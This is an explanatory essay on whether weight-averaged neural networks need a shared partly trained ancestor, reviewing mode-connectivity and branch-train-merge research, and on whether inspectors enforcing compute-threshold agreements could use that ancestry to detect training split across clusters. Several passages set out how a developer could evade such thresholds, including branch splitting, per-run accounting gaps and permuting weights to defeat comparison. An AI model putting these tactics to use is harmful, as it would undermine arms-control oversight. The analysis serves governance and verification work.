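# The common ancestor that weight-averaged models need, and whether inspectors can use it to trace coordinated training

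## Weight averaging, split training and what an inspector wants to know

Weight averaging combines several neural networks into one by taking the mean of their corresponding weights, which are the numbers the networks learned in training. The combined network usually works if the originals began as copies of the same partly trained network, and usually fails otherwise.

Whether weight-averaged models need a common ancestor may matter for arms-control-style agreements on AI. Several governments and research groups have set or proposed thresholds for the computation used to train one model. A developer could try to stay under a threshold by training several models separately and averaging their weights at the end. If those models need a common ancestor, and the ancestor leaves a mark in the finished weights, inspectors could make the developer declare that ancestor and then check the declaration.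 Both conditions are open to doubt.

### From random numbers to a trained model

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose behaviour depends on numbers called weights, or parameters. Before training, a program sets the weights to random values, called the random initialization. A single integer, the random seed, determines these values, so anyone who uses the same software and seed gets the same starting weights. The network can't make useful predictions until it has been trained.

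Training changes the weights in many small steps. For a language model, each step takes a batch of text, compares the network's predictions with the tokens (words or word fragments) that come next, and shifts the weights to reduce the error. The usual measure of error is the loss, the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network gave to the correct token. Researchers often quote perplexity instead, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss. Lower is better for both. A network that always gives the correct token a probability of one in ten has a loss of about 2.3 and a perplexity of 10, as if it were guessing among ten equally likely tokens.

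A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved during training. A seed checkpoint is a partly trained checkpoint that a developer copies several times in order to train each copy separately. The copies are called its branches. A seed checkpoint is a complete set of weights that may have taken months of computing to produce, unlike a random seed, which is a single integer chosen before training starts. Two models with the same random initialization do have a common ancestor, meaning an earlier set of weights from which both descend, but the argument below concerns ancestors that are already at least partly trained.

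Averaging is simple arithmetic. If weight number 4,017 is 0.2 in one branch and 0.6 in another, it becomes 0.4 in the averaged model, and every other weight is averaged the same way. An engineer can also give some branches more influence than others. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, contrast such merges with ensembles, which keep all the models in service and combine their predictions. A merged model takes no more compute to run than one of the models that went into it. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, an external study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, say that merging parallel training branches is standard at some providers, and cite Meta's Llama team.

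Averaging the weights of two networks trained separately from the start typically produces a bad network, even when both originals are accurate. Song and Zheng explain that the order of the units inside a network is arbitrary, so weight 4,017 may serve one purpose in the first network and an unrelated one in the second, in which case their average serves neither. Branches of one seed checkpoint mostly avoid the problem because they inherit the same order.

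### Why regulators count computation

A regulator would prefer to limit what a model can do. But as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) says in a post on its proposed thresholds, nobody knows a model's capabilities until someone has trained it, and by then it may be too late. A developer does, however, have to plan and pay for computation in advance. Computation is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is one elementary calculation on decimal numbers.

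Erben and colleagues add that outsiders such as cloud companies could check a model's training compute without seeing trade secrets, and that a rule based on it would mainly affect the developers with the most money. A common estimate multiplies the number of weights by the number of training tokens and then by six. Erben and colleagues put the pre-training of Meta's Llama 3 405B, which has 405 billion weights, at about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, or some 15.6 trillion tokens by that formula. Training compute is statistically linked to capability. In a comparison of 231 language models, the larger training runs tended to reach a lower loss. The link is weakening, because better algorithms get more out of each operation and further training after the main run can add a good deal of skill with fairly little compute.

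Three thresholds give an idea of the range.

The lowest threshold comes from a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need a report and inspectors' approval, and a separate cap of 10^23 FLOP would apply to further training of existing models. The ban would have covered DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. MIRI, where the draft originated, says it chose a low threshold out of caution, because nobody knows how much computation a dangerous system would need, and that it is not attached to the exact numbers.

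The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities". The Act does not ban such a model, but its provider must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. These duties began to apply on 2 August 2025. Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP because they think the current one covers too many older models.

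A commenter on MIRI's post says that California's SB 53 sets the frontier-model threshold at 10^26 FLOP and includes later fine-tuning in the count, and describes an executive order by President Trump as undermining the law. Which of these figures has legal force makes little difference to the question of common ancestors, since all three use the same kind of count.

### One effort in many pieces

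According to *The Closing Window* (2026), a training threshold works only if advanced models need large clusters of monitored chips and models below the threshold stay harmless. Split training threatens the first condition. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) compares it to "structuring" in finance, where a money launderer breaks a large sum into deposits too small to report. Splitting is fairly easy to spot inside one cloud company, which sees all its own data centres, and much harder across several. The same paper suggests that splitting is less of a worry for thresholds set just above today's models. A new generation of models generally needs at least ten times the computation of the last, so an evader would have to spread the work over more than ten providers.

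How practical split training is depends on how much the pieces must communicate. In ordinary large-scale training, copies of the model on different chips synchronise constantly over very fast links. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) describes newer methods that cut this traffic, often by as much as a factor of 500. INTELLECT-1 was trained over the public internet on machines that synchronised only once every 38 minutes. Investigators might still recognise this pattern from data volumes and network addresses, but cloud companies would have to share what they know, and an operator could lengthen the intervals or disguise the traffic.

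The limiting case is averaging only at the end. In a procedure such as branch-train-merge, the branches exchange nothing between copying the seed checkpoint and the final merge, so a developer could carry the files on a disk.

Split training could weaken one of the rules in Scher and colleagues' draft agreement. The draft would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s, a common AI chip, outside monitored facilities, partly because one such cluster would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. Ten clusters of that size, each training its own branch, would together reach that total in about 73 days. The draft forbids networking small clusters to evade the rule, but ten unconnected clusters are a less obvious violation. Any of them that trained past 10^22 FLOP without a report would still break the agreement by itself.

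Declared training also raises the question of how to count compute across runs. Suppose a developer spends 9 × 10^23 FLOP on a seed checkpoint and 9 × 10^22 on each of ten branches. Every run stays below its cap, but the merged model took 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP to produce, nearly twice what the draft allows for a single run. The draft defines a training run as any computational process that optimizes a model's parameters, and a lawyer could argue either way about whether ten branches and an average are one process. The draft also restricts research into training methods designed to evade the thresholds, which at least shows an intent to prevent evasion.

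Erben and colleagues propose counting the shared base once, then adding the computation specific to each branch, which gives the 1.8 × 10^24 above. If an inspector instead counted the seed checkpoint's full computation for every branch, the sum would be 9.9 × 10^24, more than five times too high. An honest developer therefore also has a reason to want the ancestor on record. The total does not measure capability, however. They also warn that merging generally brings diminishing returns on computation, and a merged model may well be weaker than one trained in a single run of the same size.

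To apply any such rule, an inspector has to know which models belong to the same project, because ten training runs in ten places may be ten separate projects or parts of one.

### The argument in five premises

No published proposal appears to use common ancestry to answer that question. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) sort the policies in eight proposals for international AI agreements, from satellite surveillance to rerunning declared workloads, and none of their categories is a test of whether two sets of weights have a common origin. Their categories are broad and cover many measures, so the absence is only suggestive. An argument for using common ancestry this way has to draw on separate literatures, taking its starting point from research on merging, its test from work on model provenance, and its purpose from compute governance.

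1. *Weight averaging works only for models with a common, partly trained ancestor.* Song and Zheng call shared pretraining the most important single factor behind linear mode connectivity, the property that lets two models be averaged without a jump in loss. The weak word is "only". Researchers have also developed ways of matching up the units of independently trained networks before averaging them.

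2. *That ancestry leaves a trace in the weights.* Fine-tuning typically moves a model only a short distance from where it began, which makes a trace plausible. A branch that trains for much longer may move much further.

3. *Developers cannot cheaply do without the ancestor or lose the trace.* Some disguises cost nothing. Anyone can reorder the units in a network's layers and adjust the connections to match, and the network will compute exactly what it did before. With *L* layers of *n* units each there are (*n*!)^*L* such rearrangements, so a test that merely compares two files number by number is useless against a developer who knows about it.

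4. *Inspectors can get at the weights.* Under the draft of Scher and colleagues, a state would hand over checkpoints on request for any run above 10^22 FLOP, including the final model. Below that level they would have no such right, and a hidden run gives them nothing to examine until its product turns up somewhere. The notification that Erben and colleagues recommend under the EU Act covers chips, training time and basic architecture, and does not include the weights.

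5. *Common ancestry indicates coordination.* Public base models, whose weights anyone may download and train further, are the obvious difficulty. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 existing models above 10^24 FLOP in mid-2025 and noted that many of these would have openly released weights. Two strangers who fine-tune the same one have a common ancestor and no common plan.

If all five hold, the seed checkpoint is something an agreement can require developers to declare and inspectors can then detect.

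The consequences depend on which premise fails. If averaging works without a common ancestor, or if the trace is easy to remove, inspectors will clear developers who have split one large effort into pieces. If the fifth premise fails, inspectors would instead suspect unconnected developers of working together. Without access to the weights, inspectors could not run the test at all. To enforce a duty to declare the seed checkpoint, they would have to rely on the developer's word and whatever other evidence they could find.

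## Why averaged models need a common starting checkpoint

The claim that weight averaging works only for models with a common, partly trained ancestor rests mostly on one kind of experiment. Researchers copy a network at some point in its training, train the copies separately, mix their weights in various proportions, and measure how much worse the mixtures perform than the trained copies.

### The loss barrier

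Let A and B stand for the weights of two trained networks of the same design, and L(A) and L(B) for their losses. For any number λ between 0 and 1, the weights λA + (1 − λ)B are a mixture of the two. Setting λ to 1 gives A, setting it to 0 gives B, and setting it to ½ gives their plain average. Together the mixtures form a straight line between A and B in the space of possible weights. The loss barrier is the largest excess loss on that line:

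barrier(A, B) = max over λ in [0, 1] of { L(λA + (1 − λ)B) − λL(A) − (1 − λ)L(B) }

The two subtracted terms give the loss that a mixture would have if loss changed evenly from one end of the line to the other. Suppose A has a loss of 2.0, B has 2.2 and their plain average has 5.1. The excess at the midpoint is 5.1 − 2.1 = 3.0, so the barrier is at least 3.0, and higher if another mixture has a larger excess. The excess is zero at both ends, so the barrier can't be negative.

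Researchers call a well-trained set of weights a mode. Two modes have linear mode connectivity if the barrier between them is close to zero, in which case the loss of their plain average is at most slightly above the mean of their own losses. Low barriers between every pair of ten branches suggest that the average of all ten will also have a low loss, but they don't guarantee it, because that average doesn't generally lie on a line between any two of the branches.

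### Two correct networks with a useless average

Song and Zheng attributed the failure of averaging independent networks to the arbitrary order of a network's units. A network with two hidden units is enough to show the problem.

Suppose a network has to compute relu(x₁) − relu(x₂), where relu leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. In network A, the first hidden unit computes relu(x₁), the second computes relu(x₂), and the output layer subtracts the second from the first. Network B is identical except that the two hidden units are swapped, along with their connections. Given the inputs 3 and 1, both networks return 2.

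| Weight | A | B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ to unit 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| x₂ to unit 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| x₁ to unit 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| x₂ to unit 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| unit 1 to output | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| unit 2 to output | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Both output weights of the averaged network are zero, so it returns 0 for every input. Other mixtures do better only as they get closer to one parent. For positive inputs, a mixture in which A's share is λ returns the right answer multiplied by (2λ − 1)², so three parts of A to one part of B gives 0.5 when the right answer is 2.

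If a layer has two units, two networks have an even chance of ending up with them in the same order. With ten units the chance is one in 3.6 million, and real layers have thousands. Permutation alignment, which reorders one network's units to match the other's, would completely fix this example, but separately trained networks may also differ in what their units compute.

### Curved paths between independent models

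The barrier in the example exists only on the straight line between A and B. If each network has a spare third unit whose output weight is zero, A can turn into B along another path that gives the right answer throughout. Starting from A, changing the spare unit's input weights to match those of unit 1 has no effect while the spare's output weight is zero. Unit 1's output weight can then move gradually to the spare unit, and the answer stays the same because the two contributions always add up to relu(x₁). Unit 1 is now idle and can take over relu(x₂) from unit 2 in the same way, after which unit 2 can take over relu(x₁) from the spare. The network is now B, although the average of A and B still returns 0.

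Something similar seems to hold for trained networks. Researchers use "mode connectivity", without "linear", for any continuous path of low loss between two modes, even a curved one. Two groups reported such paths in 2018. *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity* (Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues, 2026) found the older methods unreliable and introduced another. The new algorithm moves one model slightly towards the other, usually a few layers at a time, rescales the weights, retrains briefly to bring the loss back down, and repeats. It found a path between image classifiers that had started from different random seeds. The training loss along that path stayed at about 0.04 or less, compared with 2.3 for an untrained network. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (Yao, Zhang and Tian, 2026) extended the result to an image generator and to a model that matches pictures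 with captions.

These curved paths don't help a developer who wants to average models, because the average lies on the straight line between the models. Finding good models along a curve also takes more training. By Tian and colleagues' figures, building one path used at least as much computation as 3,584 passes through the training data, compared with 30 passes to train each of the two endpoint models. Yao and colleagues point out that a straight low-loss path typically requires either a shared early stage of training or a rearrangement of the units.

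### Copying a network partway through training

In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) tested how early in training two networks can separate and still be fit for averaging. They trained a network for *k* steps, made two copies and trained both to completion. The copies learned from the same images, but in different random orders and with different random augmentation (small alterations, such as cropping, that add variety). They then measured the error rate at 30 evenly spaced points on the line between the finished copies and subtracted the mean error rate of the two copies. This calculation differs slightly from the formula above, but the difference hardly matters when both copies are about equally good. They averaged the results over nine combinations of initialization and data order, and counted a rise of less than two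 percentage points as no barrier.

At *k* = 0, the copies shared only their random initialization. In four of the five standard networks, the error along the line rose to the level of random guessing. In the fifth, LeNet, a small network that classifies handwritten digits, the error rose by less than one point. The barrier shrank as *k* grew, and in every network it vanished well before the end of training.

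| Network | Training images | Barrier in test error gone from | Share of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST (handwritten digits) | step 0 | 0% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | step 1,000 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | step 2,000 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet (a large photo collection) | epoch 28 | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | epoch 18 | 20% |

LeNet and ResNet-20 have almost the same number of weights (266,000 and 274,000), so size alone doesn't explain why ResNet-20 needs shared training and LeNet doesn't.

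Copies made later in the experiment had less time to drift apart, which could have explained why they averaged better. Frankle and colleagues repeated it for ResNet-20 and VGG-16, training the copies for the full number of steps, however late they split, and the barriers were indistinguishable from before. In these networks, the result depended on the state of the weights at the split rather than the length of the branches. Two ResNet-20 branches could share 2,000 steps, train separately for another 61,000 and still average well.

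The seed checkpoint may represent only a small share of the computation, which makes an inspector's job harder. But the share was much larger for the ImageNet networks, and it also depends on how error is measured. When Frankle and colleagues measured error on the training images instead of the test images, ResNet-50 needed a longer shared stage, and Inception-v3 never became stable in the range they examined.

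Later work has repeated the basic finding. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) reports that the loss along the line also falls with later splits in ResNet-110, a much deeper relative of ResNet-20, trained on a harder set of photographs. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) tests whether seeing the same data in the same order is enough to connect two branches that have no common ancestor. The branches split off from two different runs at the same epoch and then received identical data in identical order, but they were not linearly connected.

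Most of these branches trained on the same images, but a developer who splits up a large training run may well give each branch different data. Frankle and colleagues cite one earlier case where small networks with the same initialization trained on separate parts of MNIST and could still be joined by a straight low-loss line. MNIST is easy enough that LeNet also needed no shared training before branching.

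### Two runs from the same random initialization

Two sites could share a random seed, a single integer, far more easily than a seed checkpoint. Frankle and colleagues' results at step 0 suggest that a shared random seed is usually not enough, and a later experiment shows that a very small difference can separate two runs that share a seed.

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, copied a ResNet-20, altered one copy's weights very slightly, and trained both copies on exactly the same images in the same order with the same augmentation. Any difference at the end therefore had to come from the alteration. At the very start of training, changing a single weight was enough to produce a large barrier between the copies. The same alterations did far less damage after 0.5% of training. After the halfway point, only changes about a tenth as large as the initial weights left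 any barrier.

Tian and colleagues found what looks like the opposite result while checking the code behind one of the 2018 papers on curved paths. The published training script sets the random seed to 1 by default, so anyone who runs it twice to get two independent networks gets two with the same initialization. Tian and colleagues trained VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 twice with the default seed and once with the seed 94. They compared the networks layer by layer using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of weights point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. Layers scored between 0.45 and 0.98 when the networks shared a seed, and at most 0.08 when they didn't.

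VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 is also one of the cases in which Frankle and colleagues found that copies split at step 0 could not be averaged. The results probably differ because of the order of the data. Frankle and colleagues deliberately gave the two copies different orders, whereas the script seeds PyTorch, a machine-learning library that normally uses the same seed to shuffle the training images. The two default runs therefore probably saw the images in the same order, although Tian and colleagues don't discuss this. Some of the augmentation still differed, because the script leaves two other random number generators unseeded. The runs also used a learning rate (the size of each training step) half as large as Frankle and colleagues' standard rate, and a lower rate early in training tends to keep copies together.

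Tian and colleagues did not try to average the two similar networks, so nobody knows whether a barrier lay between them. Similar weights don't prove there was none. Kwok and colleagues found that the distance between weights correlated closely with barrier height in image classifiers trained from scratch, but hardly at all in fine-tuned language models.

The outcome seems to depend on how much randomness enters during the unstable first phase and how strongly the training procedure amplifies it. In Kwok and colleagues' experiments, larger batches, a slower build-up of the learning rate and a wider, shallower network all made training more stable. Adam made it less stable, which matters because developers usually train language models with Adam or a close variant. Even a wide, shallow network with a slow build-up still had a barrier when it was altered at initialization.

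Two sites could share a random seed instead of a seed checkpoint, but only if they also used the same data order and software on perfectly deterministic hardware. Both could then compute the same first few thousand steps and arrive at the same checkpoint, which would give their models a common, partly trained ancestor without the sites exchanging any weights. This would duplicate the computation for that stage, and a discrepancy in one weight near the start could make the plan fail.

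### What early training settles

Swapped units do not appear to explain why two networks trained from the same random initialization drift apart. When Kwok and colleagues reordered one network's units to match the other's, the barrier between them did not fall. They conclude that the networks had probably learned different functions, though they allow that a better matching method might have lowered the barrier.

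Another explanation concerns gradients, the numbers that describe how much the network's output changes when each weight changes slightly. Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar (2024), in *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens*, show what would happen if the gradients stopped changing after the split. Let C be the seed checkpoint, *f*(C) its output for some input, and *g* the gradient at C. With a fixed gradient, the output for any later weights θ is

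*f*(θ) = *f*(C) + *g* · (θ − C)

Replacing θ with the mixture λA + (1 − λ)B gives λ*f*(A) + (1 − λ)*f*(B), so the mixed network returns the same answer as an ensemble that runs both networks and mixes their outputs. Ensembles usually perform at least as well as their members on average, so there would be no barrier. The swapped-units example badly violates the assumption, because raising the weight from x₁ to unit 1 increases the output in network A and decreases it in network B.

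Jeffares and colleagues tested the idea by repeating the ResNet-20 experiment and recording how much the gradients changed over one epoch. The barrier disappeared at about the time the gradients settled, most clearly in the final layer. But gradients in other parts of the network kept changing after averaging began to work. The researchers also tried a network first trained on a different set of images. Its barrier was much lower, and the gradients in its hidden and final layers settled earlier, but the gradients of the weights that rescale signals between layers changed more than without this earlier training. They conclude that stable gradients can't fully explain the effect.

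*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* examines the matrices of weights between layers. A matrix's top singular vectors are the directions in which it amplifies signals most. Branches that shared an early stage of training agreed on these directions and had low barriers between them, while branches that didn't share one had neither property. On this account, early training fixes the main directions, and the branches then learn the details separately. The evidence is correlational, but it gets some support from concurrent work the paper cites, in which algorithms for reordering units also matched the top singular vectors.

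*Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* reports that a low-loss line between two branches can vary in curvature, which is roughly how sharply the loss rises when the weights move off the line. Curvature still varied strongly along the line when the branches split late enough that the loss barrier between them had almost disappeared. Two branches can therefore average well even if they split before training has completely settled where they will end up.

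These explanations come mainly from work on image classifiers, and none proves that averaging must fail without a common ancestor. They do give some reason to expect larger models to need one too, since independent runs would have to reach compatible weights by chance.

### Language models

Fine-tuning is the easiest case for averaging, because the branches share all of pre-training, the long main stage in which a model learns from a broad body of data. In *Model Soups*, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) averaged several models fine-tuned from the same pre-trained model. The average was often more accurate than the individual models.

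But a longer shared stage does not always make branches easier to average. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, an older language model, from checkpoints saved after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pre-training. When they perturbed one of two otherwise identical copies, the last checkpoint produced the largest barriers on two of the five tasks. OLMo, a newer language model that they fine-tuned on school mathematics problems, also became less stable with longer pre-training in some cases. The researchers suspect that very long pre-training makes a model brittle, and they describe the training behaviour of models with billions of weights as severely understudied.

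Evidence from pre-training comes largely from averaging successive checkpoints of a single run. *Early Weight Averaging meets High Learning Rates for LLM Pre-training* (Sanyal, Neerkaje and colleagues, 2023) did this with Pythia-1B, a public language model with a billion weights. Averaging began to help at about step 8,000, after some 17 billion tokens and roughly 6% of the way to the last checkpoint evaluated. Before that, it could make the model worse. The researchers also mixed pairs of checkpoints in different proportions. They found a barrier between steps 2,000 and 20,000, while the later pairs they tried were linearly connected.

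The checkpoint at step 2,000 is a direct ancestor of the one at step 20,000, so descent alone does not make two sets of weights fit for averaging. It also seems to matter whether the ancestor is past the unstable early phase. But Pythia's checkpoints all lie on a single path, and two branches that left it at step 8,000 might still have ended up too far apart to average. Sanyal and colleagues also caution that the sudden change at that step may not occur in every Pythia model.

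Averaging checkpoints from a single run has since become an active line of research. *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2025) lists several earlier studies in which averaging sped up training. *Extra-Merge* (2026) uses the plain mean of recent checkpoints as its baseline, citing evidence that a plain mean works better than weighted averages. In its experiments with a small GPT-2 model, the mean covers eight checkpoints saved 500 steps apart.

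Two papers from 2026 describe something closer to split training. *Decentralized Instruction Tuning* divides the training datasets into groups and fine-tunes one copy of the same starting model on each group. The copies exchange nothing during training and can run on separate hardware. They are averaged once at the end, with each copy weighted by the number of tokens it trained on. The total number of training tokens is the same as for one joint run, so dividing the work this way would interest someone trying to stay below a compute threshold.

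*Trajectory Soup* (2026) applies averaging to mid-training, a stage between pre-training and fine-tuning. The method averages the best few checkpoints from each branch, then averages the results across branches. The paper reports that adding branches kept improving downstream performance after further training of a single branch had stopped helping. If that holds more widely, developers will have ordinary commercial reasons to train in branches, and doing so will be weak evidence that they intend to evade a rule.

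*Task Vector Descent* (2026) suggests two reasons why large language models may be especially suited to linear averaging. One is the shared early training that Frankle and colleagues studied. The other is the models' width, since sufficiently wide networks may have low barriers between them even after separate training, if their units are first aligned. Without alignment, wide models still need a common ancestor. Branch-train-merge, for example, fails when its branches start from random initialization.

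Averaging can fail even when the models share a starting checkpoint. According to *Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026), merging methods that assume small changes from that checkpoint fail once the models have moved far apart, for example after mid-training on different subjects.

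## How much training the branches must share in branch-train-merge

*Branch-Train-Merge* (Li, Gururangan and colleagues, 2022) measured how much training language-model branches must share. The experiments kept total computation fixed and varied how much of it came before the model was copied into branches, from none to all. The models were small, with 125 million to 1.3 billion weights, and the largest experiments took about 7,000 V100 chip-hours. Even at a V100's peak speed, that is about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, or about 1/300 of the limit on training runs in Scher and colleagues' draft agreement. Several later studies use larger models, but none of those discussed below repeats this comparison for weight averaging.

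### One seed phase and eight branches

The procedure starts with a seed phase, in which a single model trains on a mixture of all the data. The developer then makes one copy of this seed checkpoint for each subject area, or domain, and trains each copy only on its own domain. Li and colleagues trained on eight domains, including US court opinions and web text, and kept eight others for testing, including computer code and research papers on COVID-19.

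In the main experiments, half of the computation went into the seed phase and the eight branches divided the other half equally. For the 1.3-billion-weight model, 128 chips trained the seed checkpoint together, but each branch needed only 16. The branches could train at different times, even on the same chips. They also made 33% more updates per second than ordinary training, because they spent less time exchanging data. An inspector looking for large clusters would have been much more likely to find the seed phase than any of the branches.

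The last step is only loosely a merge. Each finished branch joins a collection, and the developer chooses how to use it.

One option is an ensemble, in which branches that predicted the text so far more successfully get more influence over the next token. If p_j is the probability that branch *j* gave to that text, and π_j is the weight it had beforehand, its new weight is

w_j = π_j p_j / (π₁p₁ + π₂p₂ + … + π₈p₈)

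Suppose only two branches are used and they start with equal influence. If one assigned the text so far three times the probability the other did, it gets three-quarters of the influence.

The other option is to average the branches. Li and colleagues tried both a plain average and a weighted one. To set the weights, they applied the formula above to a sample of text from the target domain to estimate how well each branch suited that domain.

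### What the averages could do

The table shows perplexity on the eight training domains when the seed phase used half of the computation. The ordinary model trained on all eight domains together for the same number of updates.

| Model | 125M weights | 350M | 750M | 1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 19.9 | 16.3 | 14.7 | 14.2 |
| Plain average of the branches | 47.4 | 19.9 | 19.0 | 18.0 |
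| Best single branch for each domain | 18.0 | 15.3 | 14.1 | 13.8 |
| Weighted average for each domain | 18.0 | 15.1 | 13.9 | 13.4 |
| Ensemble | 17.2 | 14.7 | 13.4 | 13.0 |

The plain average did worse than the ordinary model at every size, even though the branches shared a partly trained ancestor and half of the project's computation. It also did worse on the eight domains that none of the models had trained on, where the largest version had a perplexity of 19.5, compared with 18.4 for the ordinary model.

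The weighted average looks much better, but its averaging weights depend on the target domain, so the 13.4 in the table is the mean result of eight different averages, each tested on the domain it was made for. A developer who wanted a single general-purpose model would have to choose one set of averaging weights. Much of the improvement may also come from a few well-chosen branches. When Li and colleagues later used 64 branches, they found that the averaging weights were concentrated on a small number of them. In models with 1.3 billion parameters, averaging improved on the best single branch only slightly, from 13.8 to 13.4.

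These results are discouraging for someone trying to evade a compute threshold. Training eight branches and taking a plain average of their weights used as much computation as training the ordinary model, and the resulting model was clearly worse.

### Changing the length of the seed phase

When Li and colleagues skipped the seed phase, the averaged models had perplexities in the thousands, even though all the branches had started from the same random initialization. Sharing an initialization was therefore not enough to make averaging work for these language models, or for most of the image classifiers that Frankle and colleagues tested.

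In tests on the two smallest models, averaging worked best when about 60–70% of the updates took place in the seed phase. But the models differed on unfamiliar domains, where the 125-million-weight model needed about 60% or more to do its best and the 350-million-weight model needed about 40%. On the training domains, a shorter seed phase was enough. If the necessary share keeps falling as models grow, it could be quite low for a modern model, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

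Ensembles were far less sensitive to the amount of shared training. At 1.3 billion weights, an ensemble of branches with no seed phase reached a perplexity of 13.3 on the training domains, compared with 13.0 when half of the computation was shared. On unfamiliar domains the gap was wider, 17.8 against 16.3. Both ensembles beat the ordinary model, which scored 14.2 and 18.4. At 350 million weights, however, the ensemble with no seed phase did slightly worse than the ordinary model on unfamiliar domains. Ensembles with a seed phase of only 10% did much better than those with none. Averaging in particular therefore needs a partly trained ancestor, and a developer who can run several models at once may not need one.

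Specialisation mattered more for ensembles than the seed phase did. Li and colleagues shuffled the eight domains together, divided the text at random and trained one branch on each part. At the largest size, the ensemble had a perplexity of 17.4 on the training domains, worse than the ordinary model, even though its branches shared a seed checkpoint. The researchers suspect that the branches had become too similar and made the same mistakes.

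A seed checkpoint can be useful without being very capable. In one test with the smallest model, the seed phase used only JavaScript code, yet the finished ensemble had a lower perplexity over all 16 domains than the ordinary model (22.0 against 22.7). A seed phase on all eight training domains lowered the ensemble's perplexity further, to 20.0. The test covered only ensembles, but if averages behave similarly, inspectors could not recognise an important seed checkpoint by its capabilities.

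### Larger models and different data

The same research group then moved to larger models but gave up averaging. In *Scaling Expert Language Models with Unsupervised Domain Discovery*, Gururangan, Li and colleagues (2023) sorted text into clusters by vocabulary and trained up to 128 branches, one per cluster. They used public OPT models with 1.3 and 6.7 billion weights as seed checkpoints, and needed only eight chips at a time to train 128 branches on 168 billion tokens in total. A selection of the smaller branches, with 5.2 billion weights in all, matched the perplexity of an ordinary 6.7-billion-weight model with 29% of its training computation. These results are for ensembles, which recalculate each branch's share of the prediction for every piece of text. Gururangan and colleagues point out that averaging doesn't suit this method, because the developer has to fix each branch's share in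 advance.

*KALAVAI* (Kumaresan, 2026) tested plain averaging with branches that specialised in code, science and fiction. The branches started from a Pythia model with 410 million weights, 7% of the way through its pre-training. Each branch trained on about 8 million tokens, while the checkpoint had already seen roughly 21 billion, so shared training made up more than 99.8% of the total.

Even so, averaging preserved some of what the branches had learned, but much less than joint training would have given. The averaged model's perplexity over the three subjects, converted from the reported losses, was 12.0, compared with 14.2 for the seed checkpoint, 11.1 for the best branch and 9.3 for one model trained on all three subjects with matching computation. Kumaresan reached 9.2 by training a small router that sets how much each branch contributes for a given text. This method worked about equally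 well with seed checkpoints from 3.5% to 100% of the way through pre-training, but it requires running all three branches at once.

Plain averages do much better when the branches train on the same data. *Trajectory Soup* describes the largest such case here, a model with 7.9 billion weights, of which 1.3 billion are active for any one token. Five branches trained on 600 billion tokens each, differing only in settings such as data order or learning rate. The best average of checkpoints from a single branch scored 68.55 on a collection of benchmarks. Averaging across three branches raised the score to 68.96, and averaging across five raised it to 69.08. These gains are small and may be somewhat overstated, because the same validation scores were used to help choose both the checkpoints and the reported configuration.

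According to the draft paper, the model had processed 30 trillion tokens before the branches separated. If so, 91% of the project's tokens came before the split. The branches' share of the computation was larger than their share of the tokens, because they trained on very long texts. At the paper's figure of 36.74 billion operations per token, each branch used about 2.2 × 10^22 FLOP, and the five together used about 1.1 × 10^23. Each branch would fall well below the draft agreement's cap of 10^23 FLOP on further training, and the five together would slightly exceed it.

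How long the branches train can matter too. In *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026) fine-tuned Qwen models with 0.8 to 4 billion weights on five tasks. They saved each branch at eight points, from 25% to 500% of the training that gave the branch its lowest validation loss. Plain averages were best when the branches stopped at 25–75% of that training. By the last point, the averages had lost 14 to 23 percentage points of accuracy, and the loss barriers between branches had grown, but only moderately.

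Frankle and colleagues found that longer branches did not harm two small image classifiers, but their branches all learned the same task. Kozodoi and colleagues trained each branch on the same 10,000 examples many times, so part of the decline probably came from memorisation. They also trained only small sets of added weights. A long branch trained on plenty of new text might behave differently.

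More careful merging recovered much of the loss. A method called TIES discards the smallest changes in each branch and resolves conflicts where branches moved the same weight in opposite directions. It worked best with branches trained well past their optimum, scoring 2.5 to 8.7 points higher than with branches trained to the optimum. But Kozodoi and colleagues note that an earlier study of other models found overtraining hurt TIES as well.

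### Branch-Train-MiX

Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues (2024), in *Branch-Train-MiX*, average only part of each branch. A language model is a stack of layers, each with an attention part, which passes information between tokens, and a feedforward part, which processes each token separately. Branch-Train-MiX averages the attention parts and most other weights, but keeps the feedforward parts of all the branches side by side. This makes the merged model a mixture of experts, a design in which a small router chooses a few feedforward parts for each token. For a token's internal representation *x*, the layer computes

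g₁(x)FF₁(x) + g₂(x)FF₂(x) + … + g_N(x)FF_N(x)

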